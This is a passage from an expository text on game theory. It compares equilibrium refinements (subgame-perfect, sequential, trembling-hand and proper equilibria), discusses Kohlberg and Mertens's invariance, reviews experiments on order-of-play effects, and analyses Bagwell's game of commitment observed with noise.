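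Players can therefore have perfect recall either because they have good memories or because the rules provide them with a record of what they did and learned. Two amateurs who play chess across a board without writing anything down see every move but have to remember the earlier ones, while players in a tournament or on a website have a log of all the moves throughout. Battigalli and Generoso call feedback cumulative if each new message repeats everything that the player has previously done and learned. They show that a player who receives such feedback needs to remember only the latest message. In Bouyer's game, a message at *v*₂ and *v*₃ that told player 1 what she had just played would give her two information sets again, however poor her memory. Her plan to repeat her first action would then again be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

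## One choice among three options, or two choices in a row

The two versions of Bouyer's game differ in what player 1 knows when she moves again, so one would expect their equilibria to differ too. Drawing one player's choice among three options as two choices in a row can also change a game's subgame-perfect equilibria, even though it doesn't change what any player knows.

### One choice among three

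Guillaume Pommey's lecture slides, *Dynamic Games of Incomplete Information*, contain a suitable game, inspired by Selten's 1975 paper. Player 1 picks L, M or R. L ends the game. After M or R, player 2 picks A or B, knowing only that player 1 did not pick L. The payoffs, with player 1's first, are:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **L** | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| **R** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |

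If neither player randomises, there are two Nash equilibria, (R, A) and (L, B). In (L, B), player 1 chooses L and gets 1 because player 2 plans to choose B if she does anything else, which would give her 0. If player 2 instead plans to choose B with probability *b*, R earns 2(1 − *b*), so L is still optimal whenever *b* is at least one half.

B is a non-credible threat because player 2 does better by choosing A, getting 2 instead of 1 after M and 1 instead of 0 after R. But (L, B) passes the subgame test because the game has no proper subgame. One would have to start after M or after R, and player 2 cannot tell these two histories apart. The every-history test rejects (L, B) and accepts (R, A). It works well here because, unlike in hidden matching pennies, player 2 has the same best reply, A, at both histories.

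Player 1 never has a reason to choose M, because it always gives her 0 and L gives her 1. If we delete M, player 2 moves only after R, so he knows exactly what has happened and a subgame starts at his move. The game is then the entry game with slightly different payoffs, where L is staying out, R is entering, A is accommodating and B is fighting. Subgame perfection rules out the threat to fight in that game, but it no longer does so once M is added back.

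### The same choice in two steps

Now player 1 decides in two steps. She first chooses between L and "not L". If she chooses "not L", she then chooses between M and R. Player 2 moves last and, as before, knows only that player 1 did not choose L. The payoffs are the same.

Player 1's second decision is alone in its information set, and everything after it belongs to the same part of the tree, so a proper subgame begins there:

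| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **R** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |

A is better for player 2 in both rows, so he chooses it in any equilibrium of this subgame. Player 1 then prefers R, which earns her 2, to M, which earns 0. At the start, she rejects L because it earns her only 1, while carrying on earns her 2. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium is therefore "not L, R, A". The profile in which player 1 starts with L and player 2 plans B is still a Nash equilibrium, but it is no longer subgame perfect.

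Player 2 knows the same thing in both trees when he moves, and player 1 learns nothing between her two decisions. The only formal difference is that she has four plans in the split tree instead of three, because a complete plan must state what she would do at the second decision even if she chooses L at the first. Each player's payoff is the same under "L, then M" as under "L, then R", whatever player 2 does. Merging these two plans gives the original table, and game theorists call the merged table the reduced normal form of the game.

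### Beliefs where no subgame starts

One repair is to require a sensible choice at every information set, whether or not a subgame starts there. Player 2's expected payoffs depend on how likely he thinks each history is. If he gives M probability μ, he expects 2μ + (1 − μ) = 1 + μ from A and μ from B. A is better by 1 whatever μ is, so B cannot be his best choice, and the requirement rules out (L, B) in the unsplit tree as well.

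In most games, the best choice depends on what the player believes. Bayes' rule does not determine her belief at an information set she did not expect to reach, because it would require dividing by the probability of reaching that set, which is zero. Pommey's slides allow any belief there. Two older and stricter concepts derive beliefs from the possibility that players make mistakes.

In a 1975 paper, Selten proposed trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. It uses perturbed versions of the game in which every player must give every action at least some small probability, as if her hand might slip. Play then reaches every information set with positive probability, so what a player plans there affects her expected payoff. A strategy profile is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of Nash equilibria of the perturbed games for at least one way of shrinking the minimum probabilities to zero.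 In the game above, player 1 sometimes slips to M or R, and player 2 loses 1 every time he then chooses B. He therefore gives B the smallest probability allowed in each perturbed game, and in the limit he never chooses it.

Selten's best-known example is a three-player game whose tree looks a little like a horse. Player 1 chooses C or D. After C, player 2 chooses either c, which ends the game, or d. If player 1 chose D or player 2 chose d, player 3 chooses L or R without knowing which of these happened.

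| Moves | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, c | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D, L | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| D, R | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C, d, L | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| C, d, R | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When player 2 moves, he knows that player 1 chose C, but no subgame starts there because the part of the tree that follows includes only one of the two histories player 3 cannot tell apart. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore subgame perfect. *Selten's Horse* (Sadanand and Tsakas, 2023) lists them. In one group, player 1 chooses D, player 3 chooses L, and player 2 plans d with probability at most ⅔. In the other, players 1 and 2 choose C and c, and player 3 plans L with probability at most ¼.

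The profile (D, c, L) is in the first group. In it, player 2 plans to choose c if he has to move. Given that player 3 chooses L, c would give him only 1, while d would give him 4. The plan doesn't lower his payoff because player 1 chooses D, so player 2 never moves. If player 1 might choose C by mistake, the plan lowers player 2's expected payoff, and the whole first group is ruled out.

(C, c, R) survives. Player 3 now moves only after a slip. L is worth 2 to player 3 if player 1 slipped and 0 if player 2 did, while R is worth 0 and 1 in those cases. R is therefore best if player 3 believes the probability that player 1 slipped is at most ⅓. Trembles produce such a belief if they make player 2 slip at least about twice as often as player 1. If both have the same minimum probability of slipping, the limit is a neighbouring equilibrium in which player 3 chooses L a quarter of the time.

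David Kreps and Robert Wilson's *Sequential Equilibria* (1982) states the requirement in terms of beliefs. A sequential equilibrium consists of a strategy profile and, for each information set, a belief that assigns a probability to every history in the set. At each information set, the player's plan from there on must be best given her belief and the others' plans. The beliefs must also be consistent, meaning that some sequence of profiles that use every action with positive probability converges to the equilibrium profile, and the beliefs derived from those profiles by Bayes' rule converge to the equilibrium beliefs.

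Kreps and Wilson's sequential equilibrium requires less than Selten's trembling-hand perfection, because a plan has to be optimal only in the limit and not while slips still occur. Suppose two players choose *a* or *b* at the same time and get 1 each if both choose *a*, and 0 otherwise. (*b*, *b*) is a sequential equilibrium, since neither player can gain by changing their choice alone. It is not trembling-hand perfect, because *a* is strictly better if there is any chance that the other player slips to *a*. Outside games with such ties, the two concepts nearly always agree. Every trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is sequential, and every sequential equilibrium is subgame perfect.

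Sequential equilibrium falls between the subgame test and the every-history test. It applies one test at each information set, even where no subgame starts, averaging over the set's histories according to the player's belief. In hidden matching pennies, player 2 believes that Heads and Tails are equally likely, so naming each side with probability ½ is one of her best choices, and the half-and-half profile is a sequential equilibrium. Sequential equilibrium does not settle every doubtful case, though. It keeps the profile in which Ashok goes to Pravda and Beatrice goes there without finding out where he is, because she is certain that he is there and sees no benefit in checking.

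### A threat that depends on the drawing

In the first game, splitting player 1's choice made no difference once beliefs were taken into account, but only because A was best under every belief. In the next game, splitting the choice matters for sequential equilibrium too. Player 1 chooses Out, Up or Down. After Up or Down, player 2 chooses l or r without seeing which of the two player 1 chose.

| | l | r |
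|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Up** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players would like to reach the equilibrium (Up, l), which gives each 3. (Out, r) is also an equilibrium. If player 2 plans r, player 1 gets 2 from Out, 1.5 from Up and 1 from Down.

Let β be the probability that player 2 gives to Down if he has to move. He expects 3(1 − β) from l and β from r, so r is best if β is at least ¾. In (Out, r), Up and Down are both mistakes by player 1, and consistency does not restrict their relative probabilities. If she slips to Up with probability ε and to Down with probability 4ε, Bayes' rule gives β = ⅘, so (Out, r) is a sequential equilibrium. It is also trembling-hand perfect, because player 1 still strictly prefers Out and player 2 strictly prefers r when the slips are small.

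If player 1 instead chooses first between Out and In, and then between Up and Down, a subgame begins after In. In that subgame, Up is better than Down for player 1 whatever player 2 does. She gets 3 rather than 0 if he chooses l, and 1.5 rather than 1 if he chooses r. So she chooses Up and he chooses l, and at the start she chooses In because it gives her 3, while Out gives her 2. "In, Up, l" is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, and so the only sequential one.

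Player 2's threat fails because the split tree restricts what he can believe. Suppose that player 1 plans "Out, then Up" and slips with probability ε at each decision. She reaches Up with probability ε(1 − ε), which takes one slip, and Down with probability ε², which takes two. So β equals ε and goes to zero as ε does. Player 2 could justify r only if player 1 planned Down at her second decision, but sequential equilibrium requires her to choose optimally there, and Down is not optimal.

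No profile passes the every-history test in either tree, because player 2 wants l after Up and r after Down.

Roger Myerson had already proposed a way to get the stricter answer from the table itself. *Refinements of the Nash Equilibrium Concept* (1978) assumes that players make mistakes that lower their payoff a lot much less often than mistakes that lower it a little. Take profiles in which every plan has positive probability. Whenever one of a player's plans earns less than another against what the others do, its probability must be at most ε times that of the better plan. A proper equilibrium is a limit of such profiles as ε goes to zero. Down always earns less than Up, so its probability is at most ε times that of Up. Even in the unsplit tree, player 2's belief that player 1 chose Down then goes to zero, so he prefers l and (Out, r) is not a proper equilibrium.

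### Whether such differences should count

Game theorists disagree about whether the unsplit tree should have the extra equilibrium. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens, in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria* (1986), argued that it should not. A player can work out a complete plan before the game starts, and the table shows what each plan earns against each combination of the others' plans. If players are fully rational, they can consider in advance everything that might happen during play. A good solution concept should then give the same answer for all trees with the same reduced normal form, a requirement called invariance.

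Kohlberg and Mertens built on work by F. B. Thompson, who showed in 1952 that two trees have the same reduced normal form exactly when one can turn one into the other by repeating four operations:

| Operation | Effect on the tree |
|---|---|
| Coalescing moves | Turns two successive choices by one player into one choice, or the reverse |
| Interchanging moves | Swaps the order of two moves if neither player sees the other's |
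| Adding a superfluous move | Gives a player a choice at a point where it makes no difference to the outcome |
| Inflation and deflation | Splits or merges information sets whose histories a player's own earlier actions already separate |

Both games above use coalescing. Another operation adds a superfluous choice. If we give the incumbent in the entry game such a choice after "stay out" and put that history in the same information set as "enter", we get the version in which the incumbent sets its prices before it learns of the entry. If invariance is right, the threat to fight should be equally unacceptable in both versions, but the subgame test rejects it only when the incumbent sees the entrant arrive.

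Deflation can erase a player's memory of her own actions. In Bouyer's game, it merges player 1's information sets at *v*₂ and *v*₃, as the signals-only convention does. The two conventions are therefore equivalent under Thompson's theorem. This equivalence holds for complete plans but not for behaviour strategies, as the guessing game without an equilibrium shows.

Thompson's transformations may turn one game with perfect recall into another by way of games in which players forget things, and it is hard to argue that redrawing a game is harmless if it changes what somebody remembers. Susan Elmes and Philip Reny proved in *On the Strategic Equivalence of Extensive Form Games* (1994) that these intermediate games are unnecessary. They dropped inflation and deflation and modified the operation that adds a superfluous move. With that and the two remaining operations, one can get from any game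 with perfect recall to any other with the same reduced normal form while preserving perfect recall at every step. This removes one objection to invariance, but because the proof concerns game trees rather than rational behaviour, it does not show that players should regard these three operations as irrelevant.

Proper equilibrium largely reconciles invariance with sequential equilibrium. Eric van Damme (1984) and Kohlberg and Mertens showed that a proper equilibrium of a table yields a sequential equilibrium in every tree that has this table. A proper equilibrium therefore survives any splitting or merging of moves. (Out, r), which did not survive, was not proper.

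Even so, proper equilibrium does not satisfy invariance completely. Suppose Up in the last game instead gives each player 4 after l and 0 after r, with all other payoffs unchanged. Against r, player 1 now gets 1 from Down and 0 from Up, so Down is the less harmful mistake. Player 2 can reasonably think Down is also the more likely mistake, so (Out, r) is proper. It also survives when player 1's choice is split in two, because (Down, r) is an equilibrium after In.

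Player 1 now gets a fourth option, a lottery that results in Out with probability ¾ and in Up with probability ¼. She could already randomise between Out and Up with these probabilities, so Kohlberg and Mertens count the option as redundant.

| Player 1's payoff | Player 2 chooses l | Player 2 chooses r |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 2 | 2 |
| **Up** | 4 | 0 |
| **Down** | 0 | 1 |
| **Lottery** | 2.5 | 1.5 |

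The lottery is better than Down in both columns, so player 1 is much less likely to slip to Down than to the lottery. If player 2 has to move, the lottery has probably led to Up, and he should choose l. (Out, r) is therefore no longer proper. If we split player 1's choice into "Out" and "one of the other three", (Out, r) is not subgame perfect either, because Up and l are the only equilibrium choices after she rejects Out.

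Anyone who accepts invariance must conclude that (Out, r) was unreasonable even before the lottery was added. A direct argument, called forward induction, supports the same conclusion. Out guarantees player 1 a payoff of 2, while Down never gives her more than 1. If she rejects Out, she must be hoping for 4 from Up, so player 2 should respond with l. Kohlberg and Mertens concluded that no rule that selects single equilibria can meet all the demands they considered reasonable, and they proposed selecting sets of equilibria, which they called stable. Their definition was flawed because some stable sets contain no sequential equilibrium, and Mertens later revised it.

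The opposing view is that a new decision point makes a real difference. A player who has turned down Out in the split tree has another chance to think, so even if her first move was a slip, her second is deliberate. With only one choice, a slip may lead her to pick any of the options. Selten's approach fits this view because it treats each of a player's information sets as if a separate agent controlled it, with the player's payoffs and an independent chance of making mistakes. Splitting a choice then adds an agent, much as it adds a self in the multiselves approach to forgetful players.

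Suppose that a firm can stay out of a market, build a small factory or build a large one. If it has to buy land first and can decide on the size later, the split tree is the right model. If the board approves a complete proposal at one meeting, the tree with a single choice is. In *Modeling Strategic Behavior*, Mailath (2018) argues that economists' models reflect their judgement about what the players treat as strategically relevant. On that view, a modeller needs to find out how many decision points the firm has.

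This does not entirely answer Kohlberg and Mertens. The objection relies on slips, and their theory concerns players who are too rational to slip. Selten introduced trembles to test plans, and it is odd if the results depend on the details of the trembles. Modellers also often do not know whether a player decides in one step or two. An equilibrium that exists in only one of the two trees then has weak support, and checking whether an equilibrium is proper is a quick way to find out if it has this problem.

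### The order of moves that nobody sees

Interchanging moves is the least controversial of Thompson's operations. If player 2 does not see what player 1 did, the order of their moves does not affect the Nash or sequential equilibria. In the version of Ashok and Beatrice's problem where Beatrice cannot find out where Ashok went, three profiles are sequential equilibria whoever leaves home first: both go to Wendy's, both go to Pravda, or each goes to their own favourite with probability ¾.

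Many people feel that the first to leave still has an advantage. Amin Amershi, Asha Sadanand and Venkatraman Sadanand developed this idea in the 1980s as manipulated Nash equilibrium. One pretends that every player can see all earlier moves and finds the subgame-perfect equilibrium of that game. If its outcome is also a Nash equilibrium outcome of the actual game, one selects it. If Ashok leaves first, one selects the outcome where both go to Wendy's, because Beatrice would follow him there if she could see him. If Beatrice leaves first, one selects the outcome where both go to Pravda.

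In Selten's horse, this rule conflicts with the rules based on trembles. If player 3 could see the earlier moves, she would choose L after D, and R after C and d. Player 2 would then choose c, and player 1 would choose D, for a payoff of 3 instead of 1. The rule therefore selects (D, c, L), which trembling-hand perfection excludes. Sadanand and Tsakas defend this selection by arguing that player 2's plan to choose c is not a threat, because he plays d in no equilibrium, and that it is therefore excessive to require him to choose optimally at a point nobody reaches. If player 3 moves first instead, the rule selects (C, c, R), since players 1 and 2 would answer L with C and d, giving player 3 a payoff of 0. Trembling-hand perfection selects (C, c, R) in both orders.

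Laboratory evidence of an order effect dates back to a 1993 experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues, who used a game like Ashok and Beatrice's. Capra, Holt and Lin (2025) recount in *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play* that simultaneous play approached the equilibrium in which both players randomise. When one player moved first, without the other seeing the move, people tended to coordinate on the first player's preferred outcome. In *Order of Play in Strategically Equivalent Games in Extensive Form*, Rapoport (1997) reported order effects in three further experiments, on public goods, shared resources and coordination. The psychologist and economist Colin Camerer suggested that knowing that others have already moved is "cognitively similar to having observed what they did", an explanation called virtual observability.

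There is a simpler explanation for the Cooper result. Two people who need to agree on one of two equilibria can use any difference between them to do so, and "she went first" is such a difference. Weber, Camerer and Knez (2004), in *Timing and Virtual Observability in Ultimatum Bargaining and “Weak Link” Coordination Games*, therefore included a game in which no player has a favourite equilibrium of their own. Three people each choose an effort level from 1 to 7. The payoffs follow the formula

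0.6 + 0.2 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.1 × (own effort).

Each player gets 1.3 if all choose 7, and 0.7 if all choose 1. A player who chooses 7 when another chooses 1 gets 0.1. All seven profiles with equal efforts are Nash equilibria, and every player prefers the one at 7. If moves were visible, the last player would match the lowest effort so far, the second would match the first, and the first would choose 7. Virtual observability therefore predicts higher effort when players move one after another, even if they cannot see each other's choices.

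Average effort was about one level higher when players moved in sequence without seeing earlier moves than when they moved simultaneously. Weber and colleagues also found an effect in ultimatum bargaining, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses. They described the effects in both games as not substantial.

Even the modest effect on effort may have another cause. In *Are there timing effects in coordination game experiments?*, Li (2007) pointed out that the groups in that experiment stayed together and learned the results after each round, and that the same person always moved first. That person could choose a high effort in round one and accept the loss to encourage the others to follow in round two. Li repeated the experiment with fixed groups of three over ten rounds and again found a difference of about one level. The effect was the same size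 when group members were only labelled first, second and last but chose at the same time.

When Li reshuffled the groups after every round, average effort with unseen sequential moves began at 3.3 and fell to about 1.2. This is weak evidence, because only nine people took part and he reports no simultaneous treatment with reshuffled groups. A simpler game with two players and two actions allows a better comparison. Both players get 0.9 if both take the risky action, and someone who takes it alone gets 0. The safe action pays 0.6 or 0.3, depending on whether the other player took the risk. With reshuffled pairs, people took the risky action in 42 of 200 choices when one moved first, and in 50 of 220 when they moved together. The shares are almost equal, although sessions varied a lot, from 8 to 41 per cent in the simultaneous treatment alone. In these games, much of the apparent effect of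 timing seems to come from having a leader in a group that stays together.

Capra and colleagues avoided the problem by giving participants one-shot decisions without feedback. They also chose games with a single Nash equilibrium, so timing could not help people select among equilibria. In their Traveler's Dilemma, two people each claim an amount between 4 and 8. Both receive the lower claim, plus a bonus for the person who made it and minus a penalty for the other. Each person gains by claiming slightly less than the other, so in the only equilibrium both claim 4. First movers claimed 5.57 on average and second movers 6.14. Among first movers, 37 per cent claimed the equilibrium amount, compared with 15 per cent of second movers.

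So timing mattered, but first movers' claims shifted towards the equilibrium, contrary to what virtual observability suggests. A first mover who expected the other player to see her claim and undercut it slightly should have claimed 8. Timing had no significant effect in the other game, in which an investor decides how much to entrust to a partner and the partner decides how much to return.

Sadanand and Tsakas tested Selten's horse on 96 people in Cyprus, with player 3 moving last in one treatment and first in the other. By accident, their version gave player 2 a payoff of 3 instead of 2 after D and L, which does not affect the equilibria. Each treatment produced 784 plays:

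| | Player 3 moves last | Player 3 moves first |
|---|---|---|
| (D, c, L), excluded by trembles | 63 plays | 40 plays |
| (C, c, R), selected by trembles | 43 plays | 34 plays |
| Player 2 plans d | 74% | 82% |
| Player 3 plans L | 64% | 69% |

(D, c, L) was more common in the order for which manipulated Nash equilibrium selects it. The difference is statistically significant in a test on individuals but not in a test that compares the separate groups they played in. Neither equilibrium occurred often, mainly because player 2 usually planned d, which player 2 never chooses with certainty in any equilibrium. Planning d was a good response to the people player 2 actually met, who were not playing an equilibrium. Player 3 chose L 64 per cent of the time, so d earned player 2 about 2.6 on average, compared with 1 from c.

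### Trees and tables in the laboratory

Other experiments compare a tree with its table. Schotter, Weigelt and Wilson (1994), in *A Laboratory Investigation of Multiperson Rationality and Presentation Effects*, gave people several two-person problems in both forms. The equilibrium outcomes were the same throughout, but the presentation significantly affected people's choices. The effect was strongest in the simplest games, where one would expect people to see through it most easily. People were much more likely to make non-credible threats, and to fear them, when they saw a game with one stage rather than several. Cooper and Van Huyck (2003), in *Evidence on the equivalence of the strategic and extensive form representation*, also found systematic differences between the two forms in games where two players have two actions each and the second mover sees the first move.

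The size of such effects varies. Some studies make a related comparison, between asking people for a complete plan in advance and letting them respond to moves as they happen. Jordi Brandts and Gary Charness surveyed 29 such comparisons in 2011 and found no difference in 16, a difference in four and mixed results in nine.

Kohlberg and Mertens could accept these findings, because invariance is a claim about ideally rational players. The findings matter more to someone using an equilibrium to predict behaviour. The results of Schotter and colleagues favour treating the trees as different games for prediction, because people took empty threats more seriously when the game had no later stage at which they could picture the other player having to carry them out.

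## A first mover whose choice is seen with error

In most of the games so far, a later player either saw an earlier move exactly or learned nothing about it. A later player may also see the move with a small chance of error. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even this can eliminate the advantage of moving first.

Heinrich von Stackelberg described that advantage in 1934, in a market where one firm sets its output before another. The first firm produces a lot, and the second sees this and produces less, because otherwise the price would fall too far. Thomas Schelling added in 1960 that such a commitment works only if the first mover cannot take it back and the rival reliably learns of it. Bagwell asked how reliably the rival must learn of it.

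### Bagwell's game

A leader and a follower each choose S or C, for Stackelberg and Cournot. (Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed firms that set their outputs at the same time.) The leader's payoff comes first:

| | Follower chooses S | Follower chooses C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader chooses S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader chooses C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Choosing S instead of C lowers the leader's payoff by 1, whatever the follower does. Her payoff is 2 higher if the follower chooses S rather than C, whatever she chooses herself. The follower gains 1 by matching the leader's choice.

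If they choose at the same time, the leader chooses C because it is better for her whatever the follower does, and he matches her, so both get 4. If the follower sees the leader's choice first, one subgame begins after S and another after C, and he matches her in both. She then gets 5 from S and 4 from C, so she chooses S. Moving first raises her payoff from 4 to 5 and lowers his from 4 to 2.

When the follower sees the move, there is also a Nash equilibrium in which he plans to choose C whatever the first mover does, so she chooses C. Subgame perfection rules out this equilibrium because his threat is not credible, just as it rules out the incumbent's threat to fight in the entry game.

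### Adding a small error

Now suppose the follower sees only a signal, *s* or *c*, of the leader's choice. The signal is wrong with probability *e*, where 0 < *e* < ½, and both players know *e*.

When the follower receives *s*, either the leader chose S and the signal is right, or she chose C and it is wrong. These two histories form one information set, and the two histories that end in *c* form another, so no subgame can begin at his move. Nor can one begin just after the leader chooses S, before chance determines the signal, because that part of the game would contain "S, then *s*" but not "C, then *s*". The whole game is therefore the only subgame, even if the signal is wrong only once in a million times.

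No profile now passes the every-history test, because the follower would have to answer *s* with S after one history and with C after the other. To pass the subgame test, a profile only has to be a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose first that neither player randomises. If the leader is certain to choose S, a follower who receives *c* concludes that the signal is wrong, so he chooses S after either signal. Her choice then has no effect on his, and she does better by switching to C, which gives her 6. If she is certain to choose C, he ignores the signal and chooses C, and she would lose 1 by switching to S. The only equilibrium without randomness is therefore the one in which both choose C, as they would if they moved at the same time. Bagwell proved that this game and the simultaneous-move game have the same equilibria without randomness whenever the follower has a single best reply to each of the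 leader's actions.

The follower's plan to choose C regardless was a non-credible threat when he could see the leader's move. With noise, it is his only best reply to a leader who always chooses C. If he receives *s*, he thinks it is an error, and he would lose 1 by acting on it. Sequential equilibrium does not exclude this plan either. Both signals can occur whatever the leader does, so Bayes' rule determines the follower's beliefs after each.

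### An equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome

Bagwell also calculated the mixed-strategy equilibria, but he based his conclusion on the pure-strategy ones. In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) argued that his conclusion depends on excluding mixed strategies. They showed that when the noise is small, the game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome (S, S).

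To find it, let *p* be the probability that the leader chooses S. The follower wants to match whichever action is more likely, so he is willing to randomise only if both are equally likely. After the signal *c*, this requires

*pe* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*), which gives *p* = 1 − *e*.

The left side is the probability that the leader chose S and the signal is wrong. The right side is the probability that she chose C and the signal is right. If *e* is 0.1 and she chooses S with probability 0.9, both are 0.09. After *s*, the corresponding probabilities are 0.81 for S and 0.01 for C, so he chooses S.

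The leader must also be willing to randomise. Let *r* be the probability that the follower answers *c* with S. If she chooses S, he chooses S with probability 1 − *e* + *er*. If she chooses C, he does so with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*r*. Her choice of S therefore raises the chance that he chooses S by (1 − 2*e*)(1 − *r*). This is worth 2(1 − 2*e*)(1 − *r*) to her, and choosing S costs her 1. She is indifferent if the two are equal:

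2(1 − 2*e*)(1 − *r*) = 1, which gives *r* = 1 − 1/(2(1 − 2*e*)).

If *e* is 0.1, *r* is 0.375. The leader's expected payoff is 3 + 2(1 − *e* + *er*), which simplifies to 5 − *e*/(1 − 2*e*). This is 4.875 when *e* is 0.1 and about 4.99 when *e* is 0.01, and it approaches 5 as *e* approaches 0.

In this equilibrium, the leader occasionally chooses C, so the follower has a reason to treat the signal *c* as evidence that she did. His response to *c* gives her a reason to choose S most of the time.

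There is a second mixed equilibrium close to (C, C). The leader chooses S with probability *e*, and the follower answers *c* with C and *s* with S with probability 1/(2(1 − 2*e*)). At an error rate of 10 per cent, the three equilibria are:

| | Leader chooses S | Follower answers *s* with S | Follower answers *c* with S | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No randomness** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
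| **Mixed, near (C, C)** | 0.1 | 0.625 | 0 | 4.125 | 3.7 |
| **Mixed, near (S, S)** | 0.9 | 1 | 0.375 | 4.875 | 2.1 |

If the signal's error rate *e* is above ¼ but below ½, only the equilibrium without randomness remains. Even if the follower always believes the signal, the leader's choice of S raises the chance that he also chooses S by only 1 − 2*e*. This is worth 2(1 − 2*e*) to her, which makes up for the 1 she loses by choosing S only if *e* is at most ¼. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed the equilibria numerically and found the same limit. When *e* is exactly ¼, the leader can choose S with any probability between ¼ and ¾ while the follower copies the signal.

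### What changes as the error disappears

The number of subgames drops from three to one as soon as the follower sees the leader's choice with any error. The Nash equilibrium outcomes change less abruptly. As *e* goes to zero, the equilibrium near (S, S) approaches the subgame-perfect outcome of the game without noise, and the other two lead to (C, C), which is also a Nash outcome of that game. The main effect of a little noise is that subgame perfection no longer rules out (C, C).

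However, the follower's plan does not converge to his subgame-perfect plan. In the equilibrium near (S, S), *r* approaches ½, so in the limit he answers *c* with S half the time. If *c* were always right, this would be a mistake, because he gets 4 from answering C with C and only 3 from answering it with S. The limit is a Nash equilibrium of the game without noise and has the subgame-perfect outcome, but it is not subgame perfect.

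Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, studied games with several leaders and followers. They found that for generic payoffs, which exclude special cases such as exact ties, at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the game without noise is always close to equilibrium outcomes of the games with small noise. The result does not guarantee this for every subgame-perfect outcome.

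### Choosing between the equilibria

The leader prefers the equilibrium near (S, S) and the follower prefers (C, C), so neither is better for both players. Van Damme and Hurkens developed a theory of equilibrium selection that combines a 1988 theory by John Harsanyi and Selten with a later one by Harsanyi. Their theory selects the equilibrium near (S, S).

In *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, Oechssler and Schlag (1997) instead asked where players would end up if they gradually adjusted their behaviour. They changed the payoffs but kept the same incentives. In one group of models, strategies that do well become more common in large populations of leaders and followers. With noise, (C, C) is stable in all these models. The set of starting points that lead to (C, C) does not vanish as the error goes to zero, even though the follower's loss from copying the signal does.

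The equilibrium near (S, S) is less robust. If leaders choose S slightly too often, followers do better to ignore *c*. Leaders then do better to choose C. As more of them do, followers benefit from heeding *c* again, and leaders return to S. In the most common model, the replicator dynamic, play keeps circling the equilibrium without reaching it. In a modified version, play that starts nearby converges to it. The mixed equilibrium near (C, C) is unstable in both.

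Oechssler and Schlag also considered finite populations in which players occasionally switch to a random strategy. If the population has more than 1/*e* members and such switches are very rare, play is almost always at (C, C) in the long run. If one leader out of *N* switches to S while the rest choose C, *s* is more likely to be right than wrong only if 1/*N* is greater than *e*, which helps to explain the threshold. In a larger population, followers should continue to ignore *s*. With an error rate of 1 per cent, the population must have more than 100 leaders.

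Only one of Oechssler and Schlag's models always leads to the Stackelberg outcome. In that model, players who revise their strategies know what everyone currently does and switch to a best reply, which they consider a strong and somewhat unrealistic assumption. Their results make it hard to dismiss (C, C) as an outcome that arises only because randomness is ignored.

Kim, in *Proposing New Equilibrium Concepts in Dynamic Games with Noisy Signals*, questions the belief that rules out (S, S). Suppose the signal is wrong once in 10,000 times and the follower expects S but receives *c*. Under Bayes' rule, he must remain certain that the leader played S. Kim thinks it more reasonable to suspect that the leader did something unexpected, and cites experiments in which people depart from Bayes' rule after very unlikely events. Kim proposes requiring Bayes' rule only if the signal's probability, given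 the expected action, exceeds some small threshold. After a less likely signal, the follower may believe anything.

If *e* is below the threshold, there is then an equilibrium in which the leader always chooses S and the follower copies the signal. With Bagwell's payoffs, the leader gets 5 − 2*e* from S and 4 + 2*e* from C, so she prefers S when *e* is less than ¼. But because she never chooses C, every *c* is an error, and a follower with enough experience would notice that he is wrong whenever he believes one. Kim's rule also permits (C, C), so it can restore the first-mover advantage but does not guarantee it.

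### Leaders with private information

The argument against (S, S) assumes that the follower can predict the leader's choice perfectly, which is unlikely if she has private information about her own situation. *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* (Maggi, 1999) studies this case. According to Kim, Maggi found that the first-mover advantage returns if the leader's private information affects her choice but does not directly affect the follower's payoff. If it does directly affect his payoff, her choice also carries information about that payoff, and the advantage may or may not return.

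A small change to Bagwell's game shows how this can work. Suppose that, for a fraction *x* of leaders, choosing S lowers their payoff by 3 instead of 1. The follower choosing S raises their payoff by only 2, so these unusual leaders always choose C. The follower knows *x* but not which kind of leader he faces. If all the ordinary leaders choose S, the follower sees the signal *c* either because an unusual leader chose C and the signal is right, with probability *x*(1 − *e*), or because an ordinary leader chose S and the signal is wrong, with probability (1 − *x*)*e*. The first is more likely if *x* is greater than *e*. If *x* is also less than 1 − *e*, the follower should copy the signal. Ordinary leaders should then choose S if *e* is less than ¼. Nobody randomises, and an ordinary leader gets 5 − 2*e* on average.

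This does not yet eliminate (C, C), because the follower would still ignore *s* if all leaders chose C. But suppose that some leaders always choose S, and that they too are more common than errors. Then both *s* and *c* are more likely to be right than wrong, whatever the ordinary leaders do, so the follower must copy the signal and the ordinary leaders must choose S. If the error rate is 1 per cent, 2 per cent of leaders of each unusual kind is enough.

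Mistakes by the leader can have the same effect. A leader who means to choose S but sometimes chooses C by mistake makes *c* informative if these mistakes are more common than errors in the signal. Oechssler and Schlag report that Adolph used such mistakes to restore commitment in 1996.

### When looking has a cost

*The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Várdy, 2004) considers a follower who has to pay to see the leader's action. Beatrice's problem is similar, except that she could find out where Ashok had gone at no cost.

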